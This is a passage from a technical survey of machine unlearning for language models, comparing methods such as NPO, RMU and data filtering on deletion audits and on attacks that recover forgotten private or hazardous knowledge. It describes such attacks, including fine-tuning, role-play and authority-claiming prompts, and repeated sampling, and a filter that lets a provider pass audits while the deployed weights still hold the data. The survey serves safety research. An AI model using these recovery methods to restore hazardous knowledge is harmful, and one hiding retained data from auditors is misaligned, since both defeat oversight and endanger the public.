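The model that trained on the harmful example first retains all the information about that example's label, but takes as long to recover as the model that never trained on it. A recovery test that counts steps couldn't distinguish the two models, although anyone who read the weight could do so immediately. In experiments on a language model with 160 million weights, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training, but Rosati and colleagues did not measure the information in those models.

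One test used two models from an earlier filtering study, each with 6.9 billion weights. Rescaling the queries and keys brought the model trained on filtered data to 69.3 per cent accuracy on the attack's training questions after 293 updates, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model without rescaling. These figures are averages of three runs that used the same attack budget and differed only in the order of the training examples. On 100 questions that the attack hadn't used, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54.0 per cent compared with 60.0 per cent. The rescaling argument in this form applies only to plain gradient descent, and other training methods need their own analysis.

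None of this contradicts the post-processing bound. A certificate on the weights guarantees that an attack works about as well on the certified model as on the reference, even if the attack rescales the weights first. But the reference may also relearn quickly. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker in practice. To guarantee that slowdown, a developer would have to prove a limit on how much progress any permitted attack can make throughout the attack's training.

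## Common unlearning methods scored on both tests

Most experiments on methods such as NPO and RMU test either deletion or resistance to recovery. A few from 2026 score the same unlearned models on several measures, so readers can check whether a method that does well on one also does well on another.

### Eleven methods and four scores

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, applied eleven methods to TOFU's invented authors and to MUSE's news articles and novels. They gave each unlearned model four scores, which run from 0 to 1, with higher being better:

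- Forgetting is the share of key words in the correct answers about forgotten authors that the model fails to produce.
- Retention is the share of key words that the model still produces about the authors who should stay.
- Leakage depends on an outsider who sees only the model's answers and tries to tell forgotten authors from made-up ones who were never in the data. A score of 1 means the outsider does no better than chance.
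- Auditability depends on the provider, who holds both the original model and the unlearned one and tries to show that unlearning changed the forget set more than the retain set.

For auditability, the provider takes the correct answer to each question and calculates

gap = average over the answer's tokens of (log p₀ − log p)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gives a token and p is the probability that the unlearned model gives it. If unlearning makes every token ten times less likely, the gap is about 2.3. If it changes nothing, the gap is 0. The audit score is the AUC for separating the forget set from the retain set by this gap, which is the chance that a random forgotten example has a larger gap than a random retained one.

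Tiwary and colleagues also tried three other ways of comparing the two models' predictions and reported whichever separated the sets best for each method, a choice that favours the methods. Gradient difference, for instance, had an AUC of 1.0 on three measures and 0.0 on the fourth.

With a three-billion-weight model and 20 authors to forget, no method passed on all four scores. These are the results for the four methods described at the start, for SimNPO, and for DPO, which here trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know":

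| Method | Audit | Leakage | Forgetting | Retention | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Audit, forgetting, retention; partly leakage |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.25 | Leakage, retention |
| NPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.22 | Retention |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 | Retention; partly leakage and forgetting |
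| RMU | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.54 | Leakage, retention |
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Leakage |

RMU removed almost every key word from the answers about forgotten authors, but its leakage score of 0.40 corresponds to an AUC of 0.80. An outsider given the answers about one forgotten author and one who was never in the data could pick out the forgotten author about four times in five. A retrained model has seen neither author, and Tiwary and colleagues confirmed that the attack did no better than chance on it. RMU's odd answers therefore reveal which authors someone asked to remove.

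The results change with how many authors the model must forget. SatImp, a method that adjusts how much each token counts in the unlearning loss, came close to passing everything for two authors, with scores from 0.86 to 1.00. With 20 authors, its forgetting score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 and its audit score from 1.00 to 0.76.

The results also change with the data. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people the model learned about in pretraining, RMU's leakage score was a perfect 1.00 at every size tested. On the Harry Potter novels, RMU had a forgetting score of 0.995 and a retention score of 0.000, so the model had also lost the material it was meant to keep. Its audit score was only 0.53 because unlearning had damaged both sets alike, leaving little difference for the provider to measure.

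A high audit score shows that the model changed, but not that it matches the retrained reference, because the score is calculated without that reference. When many other documents repeat the deleted one, exact retraining leaves the gap near 0, so a correct deletion could fail the audit. Gradient difference passed the audit with an AUC of 1.00, although the model lost most of what it should have kept.

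None of the four scores involves an attempt to recover the data. The forgetting score comes from asking the model plain questions, without rewriting the prompts or training the model further.

### A filter in front of the original model

Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy that a provider can add to any of the eleven methods. The first stage, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model until the average gap on the forget set reaches a target of 6, while keeping the gap on the retain set near 0. At a gap of 6, a typical token of a forgotten answer is about 400 times less likely than it was in the original model. GapWiden raises the audit score but also makes the forgotten authors easier for outsiders to spot.

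The second stage, GapVeil, hides the difference from users:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates the gap between the two models for that draft.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise the original model drafts again, without the content words of the rejected drafts. After three such attempts, the user receives the draft with the smallest gap.

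Leaving aside the limit on attempts and the banned words, the probability that a user receives the answer y to the question x is

p₀(y|x) / Z if the gap is at or below the threshold, and 0 otherwise

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The p₀ in this formula is the original model, which trained on the forget set and still writes every answer. The unlearned model only decides which answers to block. In the terms that Cooper and colleagues use, this is suppression by a filter, and the deleted data still influence the weights that the provider is running.

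The system nevertheless scores well. In the three-billion-weight test, the eleven methods' average scores rose from 0.91 to 1.00 on the audit, 0.77 to 1.00 on leakage, 0.80 to 0.90 on forgetting, and 0.54 to 0.72 on retention. A provider could show a regulator these scores while its deployed weights still held what the model had learned about every author it was supposed to forget.

The leakage figure also makes the filter look better than it is, because the score treats any AUC below 0.5 as perfect. Tiwary and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage in either direction and found that it was still between 0.11 and 0.15 with the filter on, equivalent to an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65.

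The filtered system replaces some of the blocked answers with false ones. For example, the original model correctly answered that an invented geologist teaches at the University of Karachi, but the filtered system answered that she has no connection to any educational institution. A real person might object more to the false answer than to the original one.

Someone who obtains the deployed weights can run the original model without the filter and recover private facts or hazardous knowledge without further work. An attacker who has both models can also calculate the gap for any text, and a large gap shows that someone asked the provider to delete that text. Tiwary and colleagues warn that an attacker with the weights of either model might exploit the gap to extract the deleted data. Their scheme assumes that the weights stay secret, and they say that using it on an open-weight model would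 carry severe privacy risks.

### Strong deletion scores and persistent questioning

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested whether knowledge could be recovered from models that had already done well on TOFU's deletion test. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, applied six unlearning methods to a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) presents the study as evidence that information a model seems to have forgotten can still be recovered.

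The researchers attacked the four methods that work by fine-tuning: NPO, SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which rewards the model for plausible alternative answers. A separate language model wrote questions about two authors the models were meant to forget, using eight styles such as role play and claims of authority, and rewrote the questions that failed to draw out the answer. Another model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

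Forget quality is TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, where anything above 0.05 passes. PrivLeak is a score based on membership inference, and 0 is ideal. For the task of forgetting two authors, the results were:

| Method | Forget quality | PrivLeak | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3% |
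| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO had nearly perfect scores on both deletion measures, yet the attacks worked on it almost as often as on a model that had unlearned nothing.

Part of the explanation is that forget quality is a weak test when the forget set is small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test behind it measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. With the 40 questions about two authors, that distance has to reach about 30 percentage points before the model fails at the 0.05 level. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, about 10 points is enough. A model that scores 0.999 on 40 questions can therefore still differ considerably from the retrained model. But sample size can't explain everything, because NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored between 0.94 and 0.99 with 400 questions.

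Forget quality also differs from the attacks in that it compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, without having the model write one. Even Gupta and colleagues' "direct" style of attack, which does little more than ask the model for a full factual answer based on its training data, succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time. Much of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from asking for written answers, with the more elaborate styles adding little.

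The study doesn't report how often the same attacks succeed on a model that never trained on the two authors, and the attack rates need that control. Such a model would invent answers, and the judge sometimes counts invented answers as leaks. Asked about one author's parents, a SimNPO model said the father was an architect and the mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. Two were wrong answers it had counted as leaks, and one was a leak it had narrowly missed.

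Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and found a correlation of 0.924 across 1,280 replies. This only partly supports the judge's scores, because a false answer can share most of its wording with the true one. For example, the reply about the architect and the journalist changes only the professions in the correct sentence.

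The main example of a successful attack is ambiguous. A SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model could guess that from the surname. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. An NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. At least some of the text meant to be forgotten was still in the weights, but how much is uncertain.

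The experiment covers one model, two invented authors and facts that the model learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove such facts more easily than facts learned in pretraining.

When Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, only 2.95 per cent of the replies counted as leaks. This figure isn't comparable with the attack rates because they scored the replies by word overlap instead of using the judge. German had the highest leak rate, at 10 per cent for every method, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

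The remaining two methods leave the model's weights unchanged. ICUL puts examples in the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question that the model should forget. SPUL adds a short sequence of learned numbers to the input, which steers the model away from the forgotten material. Their forget quality fell as the request grew:

| Authors to forget | SPUL | ICUL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
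| 10 | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The larger tests are also stricter, so some of this decline would appear even if the methods worked equally well at each size. Gupta and colleagues didn't attack either method, because neither had convincingly made the model forget the larger sets. Anyone with the weights can recover the knowledge by leaving out the added prompt and using the original model.

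### How the ranking depends on the attack

RMU did worst in Gupta and colleagues' study, especially against prompts that asked the model to complete a passage, 95 per cent of which succeeded. It did best in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), which tested models after a question-and-answer conversation. Many models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered some accuracy after the conversation, even when it was unrelated to the forgotten subject, but the accuracy of RMU's models barely changed. When the conversation concerned the forgotten subject, RMU's models answered even fewer questions correctly, which is consistent with RMU's scrambling of activations on such text.

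*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that indirect questions, which require the model to combine several facts, often recover more knowledge than questions that ask for a fact directly. After unlearning, a model may fail to answer "Who wrote this novel?" but still be able to use the author's name in a longer chain of reasoning.

Some knowledge that remains after unlearning can be detected without any attack. Anthropic examined 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. The methods tested included gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

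Developers could therefore choose different methods depending on which of these studies they used. Gupta and colleagues also found that the questions that leaked most under one method seldom leaked most under another. The correlations between methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, though errors by the judge would also lower them.

### Dividing up what the two models reveal

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) examined the models' activations instead of their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. On both TOFU and MUSE, the probe could still do this after unlearning with all the major methods they tried, even when the models' forget quality suggested success.

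A probe's accuracy sets a minimum on how much information the activations contain about whether a text is in the forget set. If half the texts are in the forget set, membership amounts to one bit of information. If a probe is right 90 per cent of the time, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits, by Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information.

Goel and colleagues then ask how much of this information was already in the original model. They use partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a label into four parts:

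- what only the original model reveals, which they call unlearned knowledge;
- what only the unlearned model reveals;
- what each model reveals on its own, which they call residual knowledge;
- what emerges only when someone combines the two.

Suppose the original model's activations contain 0.8 bits of information about whether a text was in the forget set, the unlearned model's contain 0.6, and 0.5 bits are common to both. The residual knowledge is then 0.5 bits, and unlearning has removed the other 0.3. The remaining 0.1 bits in the unlearned model are new and could come from the unlearning itself, for example from RMU scrambling the activations.

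Goel and colleagues estimate the common part by training two classifiers, one on each model's final layer, to predict the label as well as they can while agreeing with each other. Their performance gives a lower bound on the residual knowledge. The researchers report that models with more residual knowledge were more susceptible to known reconstruction attacks, in which an adversary tries to rebuild the forgotten text. They suggest using a related score to decide when a model should decline to answer.

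This score compares the unlearned model with the original, whereas Hsu and colleagues used "residual knowledge" for a comparison with a retrained model. Using the original takes less compute but makes the score harder to interpret as a deletion test.

For example, the forget set might contain 20 questions about each of 20 authors. A classifier that sees some of these questions can learn the authors' names and recognise the others. It could do so even on a retrained model, because a language model's activations have to represent whatever name it is reading. To correct for this, an auditor could subtract the score of a retrained reference:

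excess residual knowledge = (shared by the original and the unlearned model) − (shared by the original and a retrained model)

That correction would make the score a useful deletion test, although it would again require retraining. Without it, a high score may reflect only a difference in topic between the forget set and the other texts.

The framework could also test for knowledge recovery if the label were changed. Goel and colleagues allow the label to be any sensitive attribute or behaviour, so an evaluator could use the correct answers to hazardous questions instead of membership in the forget set. The score would then estimate how much of the dangerous knowledge is still readable inside the network, much like the tool Song and colleagues used on TOFU.

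In either role, the score is better at detecting failed unlearning than at certifying success. Goel and colleagues suggest that a score approaching zero might certify unlearning, but their estimate is a lower bound, and a stronger classifier or another layer might reveal more. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that even a true value of zero wouldn't rule out fast relearning.

### Comparing privacy, copyright and hazard benchmarks

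As of December 2026, no published study appears to run both membership inference and relearning on the same set of unlearned models across private facts, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. The closest is *Leak@k* (2025), which covers TOFU, MUSE and WMDP but uses only one kind of attack. The attack is to put the same question to each model k times, with some randomness in the answers, and measure how much forgotten knowledge appears in at least one answer.

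Repetition matters because small probabilities add up. If a model reveals a fact in 2 per cent of its answers, someone who asks a hundred times will see the fact at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Most benchmarks check only the model's most probable answer, so they would score this fact as forgotten. *Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail under ordinary sampling.

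On WMDP's biosecurity questions, RMU leaked more as the number of attempts rose, provided that the answers were random enough. Lucky guesses explain some of this on multiple-choice questions, but the same trend appeared when the study measured how closely the model's text matched the correct answer. NPO stayed at 26 per cent regardless of the number of attempts, but fine-tuning on a few harmless examples undid much of this apparent resistance in Łucki and colleagues' tests.

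A rough comparison across the three settings is possible by combining Tiwary and colleagues' leakage scores with the number of training steps that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues needed to restore biosecurity knowledge at their highest learning rate. All the models have seven or eight billion weights. Retention scores are in brackets, because a low one means that the model is badly damaged:

| Method | Private facts (TOFU, 20 authors): leakage | Copyright (MUSE, novels): leakage | Hazard (WMDP): steps to relearn |
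|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.87 (0.60) | 0.90 (0.59) | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 0.91 (0.02) | 0.87 (0.64) | 50 |
| RMU | 0.48 (0.99) | 0.89 (0.00) | 23 |

None of the three methods did well in every case. RMU kept the TOFU model useful but made the forgotten authors easy to spot, and ruined the model on the novels. Gradient difference had the best leakage score on TOFU but destroyed almost everything the model should have retained. NPO was the most consistent, but a short attack still brought back the model's biosecurity knowledge.

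The rows describe different models. Each team chose its own settings, and even Tiwary and colleagues trained RMU with a learning rate a hundred times higher on MUSE than on TOFU. Readers can therefore tell little from a method's name about how strongly it changed the model, and RMU's poor retention on the novels may come from its settings.

A proper comparison would fix the starting model and the amount of damage allowed, then run a strong membership attack and a wide search of relearning settings on every unlearned model. TOFU and MUSE would make this fairly easy because both supply a retrained model for comparison, which WMDP lacks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an adversary who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method.

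## Filtering and modular training as ways to pass both tests

NPO, RMU and similar methods start from a model that has already learned from the data. A developer can instead keep the data out of training, or train the model so that what it learns from the data ends up in a part the developer can remove later. Either approach could in principle pass both tests. A model that never trained on a document is already the retrained reference for that document. An attacker can't recover knowledge the model never had, though they can still teach it that knowledge.

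### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the web text, go straight into the training data.
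2. **Classifier.** A small model reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to contain hazardous knowledge.

Running both filtering stages on all the data added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. A stricter version, which skips the classifier and drops everything the blocklist catches, removed 8.4 per cent of the web documents, or about 35 million.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, leaving out 405 that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. Strict filtering lowered the score from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the score fell from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, about what random guessing would score. The average score on general tests fell by only half a percentage point.

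The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-hoc safeguards had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text.

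All these attacks used one learning rate. Filtered models looked less resistant at the highest rate that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried, and under the rescaling attack of October 2026. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many, since their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost would not stop an attacker who found a suitable existing collection.

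O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models still answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

Filtering may not help against every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Such differences are hard to explain because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

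### Whether a filtered model passes a deletion test

Deletion is exact by definition for the 35 million documents that the strict filter removed. The developer only has to show that the documents stayed out of training. It could commit to the training data in advance and then prove that it trained the model on that data, if such proofs became fast enough for large models.

Current practice falls far short of proving deletion. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution because they concern hazardous biology. Several leading developers say they filter their data, but the team found that none gave precise details of what they had removed.

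The filter also misses some documents. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, although more than half of what it flagged was harmless. If a corpus contained a million hazardous documents, a filter with that catch rate would miss 20,000, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers in WMDP's collection. The model might learn little from them if they were spread across hundreds of millions of other documents. But if a missed document's author asked for its deletion, the filter would not have removed it from the training data.

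The filter selects by subject, but a deletion request names a person or a text. A hospital record that mentions none of the blocked terms would pass the filter and be used in training. If the patient later asked for its removal, the developer would have to retrain. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, which they didn't train to compete with the best of their size, retraining would take about 15,600 hours of chip time, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

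### Filtering single tokens

A document about cooking may include one paragraph on food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge.

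A small classifier marks the medical tokens, and training then uses either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each marked token with a blank marker so that the model never reads it.

Removal worked better. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and their scores in other subjects hardly changed.

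Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-weight model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did, using whichever learning rate reached that level fastest. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, while the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

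Token filtering is a weaker form of deletion because the rest of the document stays in the training data. If a hospital record reads "Anna Berg of 12 Mill Lane has lupus", a medical filter might remove only the last word, and the model would still train on the patient's name and address. With loss masking, even "lupus" still affects the weights, because the word stays in the context when the model learns to predict the next sentence. Changing the filter to mark the whole record would amount to document filtering.

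Filtering also depends on accurate labels. The classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford added random errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text partly makes up for a poor classifier, but it also removes some useful knowledge. That may be acceptable when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, but when the goal is to delete a named document, any token the filter misses has not been deleted.

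### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds gradient ascent to filtering, also with medicine as the target. A classifier ranks the documents in the corpus by medical content, and the developer removes the top 20 per cent by token count. The model then trains on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one gradient ascent step on documents from the top 5 per cent.

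Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model. Here ordinary training continues between the ascent steps, and the damage to general text was small. The recovery test was again to fine-tune on medical articles until the model predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Method, at about a billion weights | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
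| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token removal | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold at 113 million weights, so it may keep growing in larger models, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. On medical questions, as opposed to articles, the model trained with token removal had caught up with DETER by the end of the attack.

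Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. It is also far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, but the two figures measure different things. A model probably learns the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns enough facts to do well in an exam, so matching another model's predictions of such articles is easier.

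The comparison with RMU also depends on the set-up. Token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as RMU in Rathi and Radford's test, but only about 1.5 times as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

DETER would fail a deletion test for the documents it suppresses because it trains on them, although in the opposite direction, so the final weights depend on them. The resulting model also differs measurably from a filtered one. Compared with no filtering, the average loss on correct answers to medical questions rose by 4.09 with DETER and by 1.27 with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test whether an auditor could use this difference to identify particular documents.

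The remaining 15 per cent of the corpus that the filter removes never enters training, so the developer could still claim exact deletion for those documents if it logged which documents went into the ascent steps. Starting suppression later would also help. If suppression began 60 per cent of the way through training, the developer could meet a later request to delete a suppressed document by returning to a checkpoint from before suppression and repeating only the last 40 per cent. In the 521-million-weight model, starting at that point gave slightly more resistance than suppression from the start, though it did more damage to performance on biology.

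### Separate modules for separate data

Filtering requires the developer to decide before training what to leave out. Modular designs postpone part of that decision. SISA does this with separate models that vote, which suits language models badly. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, use a mixture of experts, a network with several alternative modules in each layer and a router that chooses which of them process each token. They build it as follows:

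1. Train an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public data.
2. Give a copy to each data owner, who adds a new module and trains it on their own data. Everything inherited from the public model stays fixed.
3. Have each owner also train an entry for the router, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text their module handles.
4. Combine all the modules and router entries in one model, without any joint training.

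The largest version has eight modules, one for public data and seven for datasets such as news, code and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion weights in total and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

To delete a dataset, the developer removes its module and router entry. No other module was trained on that data, and the shared parts never changed, so the remaining model is the same one the developer would have built if the data's owner had never taken part. This is exact deletion, and it takes no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but stayed about as good at most other tasks.

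In an optional last step, Shi and colleagues tune all the router entries together on public text, some of it chosen because it resembles the private datasets. This raised the average score on 31 tasks from 51.3 to 52.4. But the entries then depend on which modules were present and what the private data looked like, so removing a module afterwards leaves a small trace of its data in the other entries. A developer who wants exact deletion has to skip this step or repeat it without the removed dataset, which takes up to 5 billion tokens of training.

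The guarantee also applies to a whole module rather than to single documents. To delete one news article, the developer would have to retrain the news module from the public model on about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the public model's training. The other modules wouldn't have to change. But if someone had pasted the article into a Reddit post, the Reddit module would still contain it. Anything in the public data stays unless the developer retrains the whole system from scratch.

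While a module is in place, users can extract some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many documents they could largely reproduce in ten attempts. The model trained only on public data reproduced 0.1 per cent, a separate model trained on the mathematics reproduced 1.6 per cent, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics module reproduced 0.7 per cent.

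For hazard removal, a developer could put dangerous biology in its own module and release the model without it. Shi and colleagues didn't test how quickly an attacker could restore the knowledge lost with a removed module. The speed would depend mainly on the public model, which was trained on ordinary web text and may already contain a good deal of biological knowledge. The developer would therefore need to filter that text as well, with the same risk of missing dangerous documents. The module would also have to stay secret, since anyone with a copy could put it back.

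### Routing updates to a removable part

In FlexOlmo, a document that ends up in the wrong dataset trains the wrong module. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to tolerate such mistakes in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which steers what a network learns from certain data into a chosen group of weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small share of every layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training data in three ways:

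- **Text labelled as the unwanted subject** passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- **Text labelled as safe** passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text** passes through the whole network and can update every weight.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Unwanted text that nobody labelled does less harm than it would in a filtered model, because the reserved weights already specialise in the subject and the model stores most of what it learns from the text there.

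Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past them. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

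With a filter, leakage by this measure is always 100 per cent, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But the largest model in this test was tiny, and a model with low average leakage could still have learned from a particular document.

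The deletion is also inexact for labelled text. A labelled document directly updates only the reserved weights, but these affect what the other weights learn from unlabelled text. Suppose a model has one ordinary weight and one reserved weight, both starting at 0, and predicts their sum. Each weight that an example may update moves by a quarter of the error. A labelled example with the value 8 moves the reserved weight to 2. An unlabelled example with the value 10 then has an error of 8, so the ordinary weight moves to 2. Without the labelled example, the error would have been 10 and the ordinary weight would have moved to 2.5. Setting the reserved weight to zero doesn't remove that difference.

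The developer could avoid this by labelling all the other text as safe, because the ordinary weights would then learn without the reserved ones. But any unwanted text mislabelled as safe would train only the ordinary weights, as in a filtered model. SGTM's tolerance of missing labels therefore depends on leaving some text unlabelled, which also makes its deletion inexact.

SGTM resisted recovery about as well as a strict filter. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using different methods to remove biology knowledge, then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered one. This took 92 million tokens of biology for SGTM, 13 million for RMU and 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles. The strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, took 92 million too,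 but left the model knowing less about those subjects. SGTM needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

One training run produces both a complete model and a safe one, so a developer could offer the complete version to trusted users such as medical researchers. But if the purpose was to delete data, the developer would have to destroy that version. The developer also has to choose which subject to make removable before training starts, and can't use the reserved weights to remove anything else later.

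### Training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applies a post-hoc unlearning method to a model, then uses that model as the teacher. The student, which is the model released, starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

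The reason for starting from a randomly initialised model comes from an experiment with models of 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean. Researchers trained one of these models to imitate a reference model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. They also trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the same reference. When they then fine-tuned all the models on Korean, the original model relearned it quickly, while the student took about as long as the reference, because matching the reference's outputs had left knowledge of Korean in the original model's weights.

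The fresh student kept much of this advantage when the teacher had been treated with gradient difference, RMU or a third method, and in some cases it relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depends on the teacher. In an arithmetic test that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU did worse than the other methods both before and after distillation.

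Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old model and lengthens the repair. β sets the scale of the noise. At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining took. UNDO needs labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, which is a large advantage when nobody can list every hazardous document.

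Distillation provides much less support for a claim that data was deleted. The student trains on unlabelled pretraining text, which can include the forget set, and learns the teacher's predictions for it. With UNDO, the student also inherits part of the old weights. At α = 0.6, every weight starts with 40 per cent of its value in the unlearned model.

A student model that never reads the deleted text can still reveal it. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used membership inference on student models to infer whether particular examples were in the teacher's training data, and concluded that distillation alone gives only limited privacy. Their attacks could succeed without using the private examples, by querying the student on other inputs whose predictions depended strongly on those examples. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*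 (2025) found that language models also pass memorised text on to their students. For 11.35 per cent of the samples, the student had memorised exactly as many tokens as the teacher.

The teachers in those two studies had not unlearned anything, so a student of an unlearned teacher should reveal less. But the student would also copy any odd behaviour that unlearning caused, such as the strange answers that identified TOFU's forgotten authors after RMU.

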